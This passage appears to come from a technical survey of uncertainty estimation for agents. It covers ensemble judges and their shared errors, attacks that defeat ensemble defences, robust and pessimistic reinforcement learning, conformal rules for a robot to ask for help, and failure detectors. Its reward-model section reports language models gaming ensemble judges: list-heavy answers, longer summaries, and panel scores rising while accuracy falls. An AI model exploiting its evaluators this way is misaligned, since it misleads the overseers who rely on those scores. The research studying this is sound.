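A panel can be useful even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product information. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, yet it outperformed every member. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

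### Searching for inputs that fool every member

None of the tests so far used inputs chosen to defeat the ensemble. An attacker, or a training process that keeps whatever scores well, can search for errors that the members share.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked an image classifier that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of one network. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 parts in 255. On a dataset with ten kinds of object, a standard attack cut accuracy from 89% to 62%. The defence looked fairly strong under this attack because its randomness and its rule for combining predictions hid which pixel changes would mislead the classifier. The researchers replaced that rule with a simple average, averaged over the randomness,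 and developed altered images that also worked against the original classifier, cutting its accuracy to 11%. On a harder dataset with 100 kinds of object, accuracy was 48% under the standard attack and 14% under the stronger one.

Because the members were layers of one network, this result is weak evidence about separately trained networks. *CARE* (2024) covers model ensembles in security applications more broadly, and also found that an attack adapted to a simple ensemble defence easily defeats it. Training the ensemble on attacks made it more resistant.

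Reward models face a similar pressure even without an attacker, because training pushes a language model towards outputs that they score too highly. Eisenstein and colleagues picked the best of many summaries using either a single reward model or an ensemble of five, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with ordinary output. The picks won 85.3% of comparisons when chosen by a single model, 87.3% when chosen by an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% when the members were pretrained separately.

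Training against the ensemble still produced odd behaviour. About 8% of the answers that human raters preferred were lists, but after training roughly half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out many of the numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All five members rewarded these habits. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a January 2026 paper, describes the same pattern in mathematics, where a panel's rating of a model's solutions kept rising while the accuracy of those solutions fell.

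Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how correlation weakens the defence. Suppose the members' errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a search picks the highest-scoring of K candidates. Apart from any constant bias, the ensemble overrates the winner on average by at most

σ · √(2 ln K / n)

where n is the number of effective votes. Nine independent judges would cut this limit by two-thirds compared with one judge. Nine judges worth 2.2 votes cut it by about one-third, and a larger search can use up that gain.

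### Why all the members can agree and be wrong

Ensemble members disagree on an input when the training data don't determine the output there and training happens to give the members different predictions. Unfamiliar input guarantees the first condition but not the second. Suppose every dark rectangle in a robot's training data was a rug. Five networks with different starting weights and bootstrap samples may all learn that dark rectangles are flat, and therefore all predict a clear path at the top of a dark stairwell.

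Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their reward models. Ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences between members change the result. Far from the training data, every member may extend the same trend in the wrong direction. Using different architectures may not help either, since convolutional and transformer Go programs both lost to ring attacks.

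Afrin and Shihab prove that no method of comparing the outputs of an ensemble's members can, by itself, reveal an error they all share. For example, if five models predict that a robot will move 10 centimetres, they may all be right, or the robot may be stuck and all five may be wrong by 10 centimetres. The predictions are identical in both cases. Detecting the error takes outside information, such as a sensor reading, a test of the real result or an assumption about how the errors arise.

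### Several models or one better one

Five separate networks need about five times the training, memory and computation of one. They can run in parallel, so the agent need not wait five times as long, but a small robot may not have room for the hardware. Heads that share a network need fewer resources but are less independent, as the robot world model showed.

In three of the four rows of the table above, the best member alone did better than the whole panel and used a fraction of the compute. This suggests that a panel of weaker models is a poor substitute for a strong one, though it does not show how a panel would compare with a larger model given the same total compute.

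Picking the best member, though, requires test questions with known answers. On Kohli's first test, the panel scored 72.0% and its average member about 67.5%, so voting is a reasonable choice for someone who cannot tell which model is best. Voting also protects against one unusually bad member, like the coding agents' worst program.

An ensemble is more useful when something can check its answers. At least one of the 15 models correctly answered 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but a mistake shared by several models often won the vote. A coding agent with good unit tests can run several programs and keep one that passes, even if most of the others contain the same fault.

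## Policies that plan for the worst or avoid the unfamiliar

Knowing that a prediction is doubtful helps an agent only if the doubt affects how the agent acts. To ensure that it does, designers can train the policy to maximise its return in the worst world that fits the evidence, its average return over the worst outcomes, or its expected return minus a penalty for relying on doubtful predictions. In each case, the policy learns caution during training, so it can act at once, without search.

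### The worst world in a set

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of a task: its states, actions, rewards and transition dynamics. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the single transition dynamics with a set M of possible ones. The agent then looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of [ min over m in M of J(π, m) ]

where J(π, m) is the return of π in world m. Tube MPC applies the same idea to bounded bumps.

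Designers often build the set around a nominal model p̂, such as a simulator. They include every distribution p over next states that satisfies

Σ p(s′) ln( p(s′) / p̂(s′) ) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p departs from p̂, and ε is the radius of the set.

Suppose a robot can take a short route past the stairs, where the simulator gives a 1% chance of a fall. Reaching the dock scores 1 and a fall scores −1, so the route is worth 0.98. A detour through the kitchen never fails in the simulator but uses more battery, so it is worth 0.85. With ε = 0.041, the set includes worlds in which the chance of a fall is as high as 5%. The short route is then worth 0.90 at worst, and the robot takes it. With ε = 0.145, the chance can reach 10%, the short route is worth 0.80 at worst, and the robot takes the detour.

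### How wide to make the set

A broad set of possible dynamics makes the agent overly cautious, partly because of how most methods compute the worst case. To keep the calculation manageable, they choose the worst dynamics separately for each state and action. A robot's policy may then have to handle a floor that is too slippery whenever the robot brakes and too sticky whenever it turns, although no real floor is both. As the set grows, it allows more of these impossible combinations, and eventually staying put has the best worst-case outcome.

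A narrow set can leave out the real danger, and so can a broad set with the wrong shape. If the simulator gives an outcome zero probability, any world where that outcome can happen has infinite KL divergence from the simulator. If the kitchen has a step down that the simulator lacks, no value of ε will make the robot plan for it, and raising ε pushes the robot towards the kitchen. The designer has to think of the step first and give it some probability in the nominal model.

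In principle, designers can set the radius from data, since fewer possible environments are consistent with a larger set of records. If nobody has measured a simulator's flaws, designers largely have to judge how much ordinary performance to give up.

### Training against adverse dynamics

An older way to approximate the worst case is to train a second agent that disturbs the first. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, point out that such training can be unstable, and that testing a finite list of bad worlds can miss a worse one between them. Their method, RAPO, uses the fact that the worst distribution in a KL set has a simple form:

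p(s′) ∝ p̂(s′) · exp(−η V(s′))

Bad next states, those with a low value V, become more likely. The method only has to find η, which sets how strongly the probabilities shift, instead of searching infinitely many distributions. In the stairs example, η ≈ 0.83 raises the chance of a fall from 1% to 5%. RAPO trains a network to predict η for each situation.

RAPO also varies the physics between simulators and trains the policy more in those where it does badly. It weights each simulator in proportion to exp(−βh), where h is the policy's value in that simulator. With β = 2 and two simulators where the policy's values are 0.5 and 1, the first gets 73% of the training and the second gets 27%.

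Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to half a metre long. For the test in unfamiliar conditions, they doubled both limits and the strength of the random pushes. They compared RAPO with PPO, a standard training method; PPO with randomised physics; RARL, which trains an opponent; and EPOpt, which concentrates on the simulators where the policy performs worst.

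| Method | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, unfamiliar conditions | Crashes, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO, randomised physics | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO lost almost no performance in familiar conditions, though it needed more computation per training step. The tracking errors leave out flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they were. The crash rates supposedly come from 20 flights each, but 20 flights can only give multiples of 5%, not 12% or 16%, so small differences between the rates mean little. Even zero crashes in 20 flights is compatible with a true rate above 10%. The load and cable also stayed the same throughout each flight, which is milder than the worst case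 the method trains for.

### What worst-case training can cost

Other results show a much larger loss in performance. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary they could find. The adversary slightly altered the agent's observations but did not change the dynamics, so this is indirect evidence about adverse dynamics. The table gives average returns on four simulated walking and running tasks.

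| Task | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training greatly improved the worst case but cut the ordinary return by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues argue that most of this loss is avoidable. In their framework, the attacks are too small to change which action is best, so one policy could be best both with and without an attacker. Training fails to find it because a full-strength adversary creates many local optima, which are robust but mediocre policies that no small change improves. Their method adjusts the adversary's strength during training and did better than plain adversarial training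 both with and without attacks.

A designer can also put the trade-off directly into the objective. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, consider disturbances δ that change each action by at most a fixed amount, as a worn motor might. Their policy maximises

ω · Q(s, a) + (1 − ω) · min over δ of Q_adv(s, a + δ)

where Q is the ordinary expected return and Q_adv is the return under the worst disturbances from then on. With ω = 1 the agent ignores disturbances, and with ω = 0 it prepares only for the worst. When a change to the policy would improve one term and harm the other, the method removes the part of the change that causes the conflict. Nie and colleagues report better resistance to disturbances with ordinary performance maintained.

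Claims of robustness also depend on the attackers used to test them. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (September 2026) trained 2,328 attackers per agent, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. They found that the training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent often produced a weak attacker against another, so an agent that survives a few dozen attackers may have faced only badly tuned ones.

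### Weighing the worst outcomes

Preparing only for the worst case ignores how likely it is. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is a compromise: it is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In a form that is easy to optimise, it is

CVaR_α = max over c of [ c − (1/α) · E[ max(c − G, 0) ] ]

where G is the return and E denotes an average. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

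The choice of α can reverse a decision. The bold policy described at the start docked in 990 rooms out of 1,000 and fell in ten, while the cautious one docked in 950 and stopped short in 50. At α = 5%, the bold policy's worst 50 runs are ten falls and 40 successes, which average 0.6, so it scores higher than the cautious policy, whose worst 50 runs average 0. The two tie at α = 2%. At α = 1%, the cautious policy scores higher because its worst ten runs still average 0, while the bold policy's are all falls and average −1.

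CVaR is a worst case over the set of worlds in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as in the model. Like a KL set, it therefore gives no weight to outcomes that never occur in the model. It is also hard to estimate, because with α = 1% only one run in a hundred counts toward the estimate. In the drone test, EPOpt, which applies this kind of objective to a collection of simulators, tracked worst of all the methods in familiar conditions, and it still crashed.

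### A penalty for doubtful predictions

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of records, as when a hospital has past treatment data but can't experiment on patients. Model exploitation is a particular danger here because the agent can't gather new experience to correct the model's errors.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, dealt with this by lowering the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

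r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model predicts a return of 10 for plan A and 8 for plan B, and the disagreement between ensemble members totals 4 along plan A and 0.5 along plan B.

| Penalty weight λ | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 | B |
| 0.25 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 0.125 = 7.875 | A |

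Both rows use the same predictions and differ only in the weight. The choice switches at λ ≈ 0.57, so the better choice depends on how much real return tends to be lost per unit of disagreement.

The theory behind MOPO gives an answer. If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the penalised return never exceeds the real one. A policy that scores well with the penalty must then do at least that well in reality. The learned policy also satisfies

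J(learned policy) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · U(π)

for every other policy π, where U(π) is the total of u along the path that π takes in the model. So it can match any good policy that keeps to well-recorded ground.

However, the required λ is large. It is 99 when rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities cancels nearly the whole reward for a step. Nobody can compute a u guaranteed to be at least as large as the true error, either. In practice, Yu and colleagues chose λ by hand and set u to the highest noise level that any ensemble member predicted. This penalises randomness in the environment as well as uncertainty about the model, whereas many later systems penalise disagreement between ensemble members.

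Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, show how much the penalty weight λ matters for a four-legged robot. They trained policies inside a model fitted to recordings of a competent walking policy, and penalized disagreement among five ensemble members. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model but failed catastrophically outside it, colliding with things or not walking at all. At 2 or above, the robot became too cautious. A weight in between worked, and they ran a policy trained from recordings alone on the physical robot. But finding that weight by trying policies on a real robot loses some of the safety of learning from recordings.

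### Ending the plan where the data end

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used a hard boundary instead of a gradual penalty. MOReL marks a state and action as unknown if any two ensemble members disagree by more than a threshold. It then changes the model:

- From a known state and action, the model predicts the next state as usual.
- From an unknown one, it moves the agent to an extra state called HALT.
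- HALT pays −κ at every step, and the agent can never leave it.

With κ = 1 and γ = 0.95, entering HALT carries a total penalty of about 20. For the household robot, that makes an unfamiliar carpet about twenty times as bad as falling downstairs, which has a penalty of 1. MOPO's penalty is milder because a policy can take a few doubtful steps and return to familiar states. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends imagined runs in unfamiliar regions but assigns a reward of 0 from then on. This deters a policy only where continuing would bring a total reward above 0.

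Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the altered model can exceed its real value only slightly. If the starting states are right, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the predictions for known actions are off by at most α, the excess is at most 2γα/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.95 and α = 0.001, that is 0.76, compared with a largest possible return of 20. The guarantee assumes that MOReL correctly separates known situations from unknown ones. If all the ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction, MOReL treats the situation as known.

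### Evidence from fixed data

These penalties help on the tasks they were built for. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, essentially the same method without the penalty, on 12 sets of recordings from simulated hopping, walking and running. MOPO scored higher on 11 of them and averaged 36.7 against MBPO's 23.5, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Many of the individual gaps were small compared with the variation between training runs. The exception was a set of recordings of a hopping robot that included expert behaviour. There, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, while copying the recorded behaviour scored 111.9.

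A policy trained with the penalty can still learn behavior that the records don't contain. In another test, the records covered a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the policy had to learn to run at a 30-degree angle. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run and 14 for MBPO.

MOReL averaged 64.4 on the same 12 sets of recordings. Without its boundary, planning in the same kind of model did reasonably well at first, but in three of four tasks the policy got worse after a few hundred updates as it began to exploit the model. With the boundary, the policy kept improving. MOReL still needed good data, and its score on one task fell from 3,663 to 1,001 when it was trained on recordings of random behaviour instead of a half-trained policy.

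Pessimism suits this setting because the option with the best score is often overrated, as in the earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar plans. If the agent first subtracts a margin for uncertainty, an option with few records must score very well to be chosen. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the possible loss then depends on how well the data cover the best option rather than every option. When an agent can collect more data, the usual advice is to be optimistic instead. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for the same reason that OpTTA's optimistic model updates worked.

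Even with fixed data, pessimism isn't always the best choice. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to maximise its average return over the members of an ensemble, with no penalty. The policy can use what has happened since it started to identify which member best describes its environment.

A choice between two slot machines illustrates the difference. The records cover only one machine, which pays 1 on half of its plays. With a large enough penalty on unfamiliar choices, the agent plays that machine forever. Without the penalty, it tries the other machine and then settles on the better one. Over 100 plays, using ten to try the unknown machine loses at most 5 on average compared with playing the known one, but if the unknown machine pays 1 nine times in ten, switching to it gains about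 40.

Across 33 sets of recordings, the unpenalised method was about as good as the leading pessimistic ones and set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. It still used disagreement between its models to decide when to end a simulated run, so it did not rely on them everywhere. It also needs an environment where a bad experiment does little harm. A robot that could be wrecked by trying an unfamiliar staircase would do better to ask someone for help.

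### When the unfamiliar places were not the dangerous ones

All these penalties rely on the assumption that uncertain predictions coincide with bad outcomes. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, July 2026) describes a simulated navigation task in which they did not.

A robot had to cross an arena ten metres square with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. It sensed distances in 32 directions, up to five metres away, but had no direct measurement of how the obstacles were moving. A planner considered 50 action sequences, each ten steps long, and scored them by

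distance from the goal at the end + λ · risk

plus a small charge for effort. Wang kept the world model and the planner fixed and changed only the risk term:

- Model uncertainty was the disagreement among three ensemble members along the planned path.
- The collision predictor was a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, each labelled by whether the robot crashed next.
- Measured distance was the smallest gap between the planned path and the obstacles where the sensors currently placed them.
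- Time to collision was the number of steps before the planned path came within 40 centimetres of an obstacle.

The table shows how often the robot crashed in 200 episodes per setting, with the same layouts each time.

| Penalty weight λ | Model uncertainty | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
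| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty made the robot crash more often. The model was least certain in open areas where it had little data and small errors grew, but there was nothing to hit there. Once the robot had seen a moving obstacle, the model could predict what came next fairly well, so disagreement near it was low. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.11 overall, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space, which was safe but hard to predict, and into narrow gaps where the model was confident but a small error meant a crash.

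The difference between 34% with the uncertainty penalty and 14% with the collision predictor is far too large to be chance. The rise from 26% to 34% is weaker evidence. Wang gives no test for it, and in a simple comparison of two groups of 200, a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. It is safer to conclude that the penalty failed to help than that it reliably does harm.

Measured distance also had an advantage because the simulator defines a collision as getting too close to an obstacle. A robot handling glassware or medicines may have no sensor that measures the danger so directly. The collision predictor needs no such sensor, but it learns from crashes, which can do real damage outside a simulator. A robot can also avoid collisions by hardly moving, and the collision rates alone do not rule that out. Wang warns that too large a penalty keeps a robot from reaching its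 goal.

This is one simulated task, and its ensemble had only three members. In a separate comparison of four world models without any risk term, planning with that ensemble led to crashes in 38% of episodes, compared with 12% to 18% for the other models, so it was already a poor planner. The robot also could not observe all the relevant information, and a collision ended the episode abruptly. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the agent sees the full state and the dynamics are smooth.

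The tasks on which MOPO and MOReL did well are closer to that description. A simulated walker that leaves the recorded movements is often about to fall over, so unfamiliar states and bad outcomes tend to coincide. The penalty also had a different purpose there, to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the model. In Wang's arena, the main danger was a familiar object in plain view. An agent may therefore need an uncertainty penalty to stop it from exploiting model errors and a separate estimate of harm to keep it safe.

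Designers can check in advance whether one signal will serve both purposes. Wang suggests measuring the correlation between a proposed risk signal and recorded accidents, and rejecting the signal if the correlation is below 0.3. This test would have ruled out disagreement as a risk signal before the robot moved.

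## Rules for when an agent should stop or ask for help

Even a cautious policy can reach a situation where every available action is too uncertain. The agent may then do better to stop, refuse or ask someone. It needs a rule for when to do so, because it will eventually make a serious mistake if it never asks, but won't save anyone work if it asks about everything.

### When asking costs less than a mistake

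Suppose a mistake costs L, asking a person costs c, and the person always knows the right answer. If the agent has a chance p of being wrong, acting costs pL on average. Asking is cheaper when

pL > c, which means p > c/L

With L = 100 and c = 5, the error threshold is 5%, so the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%. If L is only 10, it should act whenever its confidence is above 50%. A robot can therefore guess which drawer holds the spoons but should ask before it puts a bowl in the microwave. If the helper is wrong with probability q, the expected loss from asking is c + qL and the threshold rises to c/L + q. For example, if the helper is wrong 3% of the time, the 5% threshold rises to 8%.

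The rule needs *calibrated* confidence, meaning that the agent is right in 95% of the cases where it states 95%. An agent that states 97% but is right only 80% of the time never asks, and its total loss over a hundred decisions is about 2,000, compared with 500 for asking every time. Underconfidence also increases the loss. Over a hundred decisions, an agent that states 90% but is right 99% of the time loses 500 by asking, when acting without asking would have lost only 100.

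Designers can correct a steady bias by comparing stated confidence with results, but other errors are odder. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had language models choose a robot's next step from lettered options, and found that GPT-3.5 favoured D and E over A and B.

### KnowNo: a robot that asks when several options remain

*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from the agent's record on cases with known answers, instead of taking its confidence at face value. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Preparing the threshold takes three steps:

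1. People label the right option in a set of calibration scenarios (400 in the experiments).
2. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. For a target error rate ε and N scenarios, the system sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score s.

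The robot then handles each new instruction as follows:

1. The language model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. Every option with a probability of at least 1 − s goes into the *prediction set*.
4. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the set, and the person halts the robot if the right option is missing.

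With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, the system takes the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.8, so any option with a probability of at least 0.2 enters the set. Someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both enter the set and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.04, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

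The method works because of a simple fact about rankings. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls among the lowest 341 is 341/401, just over 85%, and in that case the right option is in the set. So

P(the right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but poor calibration produces larger sets and more questions. In the kitchen test below, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 both led to the right plan 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help in 67% of tasks with PaLM 2 and would have asked in 86% with GPT-3.5.

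(The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. KnowNo adjusts the threshold so that, with 99% confidence, the guarantee holds for the set it actually has.)

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds up the model's probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until the sum reaches a chosen threshold. They tuned the simpler rule to find the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

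| Test on a real robot | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
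| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the sorting test, the robot asked for help at 87% of steps when the researchers used the model's probabilities without adjustment and added them up until they reached 75%.

KnowNo met its target for planning in both tests, but in the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks. Its guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the robot can still fail when carrying out a correct one. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the language model receives an accurate description of the scene. The robot asked for help often, partly because the researchers had deliberately made some instructions ambiguous. *Introspective Planning* tries to match a planner's uncertainty to the actual ambiguity of a task by giving the language model worked examples of how to reason about that ambiguity.

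A single error rate also fits poorly with the cost threshold. The 85% is an average over all scenarios, so the other 15% could include every scenario with a metal bowl. If preventing fires matters more than putting apples in the right bin, the designer needs a separate, stricter target for dangerous actions, with its own calibration data.

### Long tasks and changed conditions

If a robot has a 95% chance of being right at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. The robot's actions also affect what it sees next, so the steps in one task are not separate draws from the same source, and the ranking argument fails.

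KnowNo deals with this by calibrating on whole tasks. A task's confidence is the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step, and the resulting threshold applies at every step. A target of 85% therefore guarantees that at least 85% of tasks go right from start to finish. The robot asks for help more often as a result, because a longer task is more likely to include a step where the model gave the right option a low probability. Labelling 400 examples took about four hours for multi-step tasks and an hour and a half for single decisions.

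A change of conditions is harder to repair. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a simple bound, in work on when to stop a long computation. Let ρ be the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The guarantee then falls from 1 − ε to

1 − ε − ρ

If one new kitchen in ten is unlike anything in the calibration data, ρ can be as high as 0.1, which lowers an 85% guarantee to 75%, but ρ is usually unknown.

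The agent can cause the shift itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a guarantee may fail once agents update their safety margins, because they then behave differently and meet different situations. For example, if a delivery robot starts leaving more room for pedestrians, they may walk differently around it.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) cites several kinds of methods for correcting a calibrated threshold when conditions change. Weighted methods give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, which requires knowing how the conditions differ. Adaptive methods tighten or loosen the threshold as errors occur, so they need prompt feedback and errors that the agent can survive. Robust methods leave a margin for the worst shift up to a certain size, so someone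 has to choose that size.

### Why learning without help can fail

All these methods start with examples of right answers. An agent in a new environment has none. Standard learning algorithms get them by trying everything, which works only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. The agent can't tell which is which until it has chosen, and it can't undo the choice. More computation or a better algorithm can't help, because the agent lacks the information to choose correctly. It needs a reset after each failure, prior knowledge of what is safe, or a mentor.

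Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that uses a mentor. It starts with a list of possible worlds and a degree of belief in each, which it updates as it observes more. Before each action:

1. The agent takes the most probable worlds, adding them one at a time until together they account for more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%.
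2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case return across those worlds.
3. It samples one world and one guess at the mentor's policy from its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do there.
4. If the mentor would beat the worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if that return is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They also bound the risk of new disasters. Take any event that has never happened, such as a fire in the kitchen, and imagine a "trap" world that matches the real one until the event occurs and pays nothing from then on. As long as there has been no fire, the evidence can't tell the trap world from the real one. If β is high enough, the trap world stays on the agent's shortlist,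 and starting a fire has a worst-case return of zero. The chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the agent's initial belief in the trap world. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it in advance.

The required pessimism can be extreme, though. If w is one in a million, β = 0.95 gives no protection, and a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. The agent is also as wary of harmless novelties as of dangerous ones. The proof assumes that the real world is on the agent's list, and it doesn't rule out disasters caused by the mentor. The calculation is also intractable except for very simple sets of worlds.

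*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of worlds with an assumption about similarity. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these chances over all steps gives the agent's overall chance. The goal is for that overall chance to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero.

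The assumption, called *local generalization*, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations, using the mentor's action for x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

K · (distance between x and x′)

for some constant K. This isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, they divide the possible situations into many small regions and let the safe action in each be unrelated to the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up.

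The goal becomes achievable if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known family that is simple enough for a standard learning algorithm to learn. The algorithm proposes an action, and the agent checks whether the mentor took that same action in a nearby situation the agent has already asked about. The agent acts if it finds such a situation and asks the mentor otherwise. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm each mistake can do.

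The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, and whose actions permanently change what they can reach. Over T steps, with n numbers describing each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Ignoring constant factors, that means asking on about 3% of a million steps when n = 1 but 53% when n = 10, and a camera image has far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which amounts to a perfect detector of the unfamiliar, something nobody has. An initial set of recorded examples could cut the number of questions considerably.

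### Detecting failure while the robot works

A robot that was likely to succeed when it started a task can also fail partway through, for instance by dropping a pot. A *failure detector* monitors the policy as it runs and raises an alarm so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. Much of the work on these detectors from 2025 and 2026 is on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed at 80% to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of unfamiliar ones.

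The paper's detector, also called SAFE, is a small network that reads the policy's internal activations and outputs a failure score at each step. It learns from successful and failed runs of several tasks. Conformal prediction then sets an alarm threshold that changes during a run, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs should trigger a false alarm.

The table compares SAFE with other signals on simulated tasks not used to train the detectors. Each figure is the percentage chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover different versions of each signal, and not every signal works with every policy.

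| Signal | Average score, unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| The policy's confidence in its own output | 54–62 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 62–71 |
| Distance of internal activations from those of earlier runs | 58–74 |
| Mismatch between one short plan and the next | 65–74 |
| SAFE | 77–78 |

The policy's own confidence was close to useless, so no threshold on it would have worked well. SAFE did better, but its score of 78 is modest. If the scores of failed and successful runs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch about 42% of failures. For a robot that fails 40 times in 100 runs, it would catch 17 failures and raise 6 false alarms. For one that fails 5 times in 100, it would catch 2 failures and raise 9 or 10 false alarms, and a supervisor might well start to ignore the alarms.

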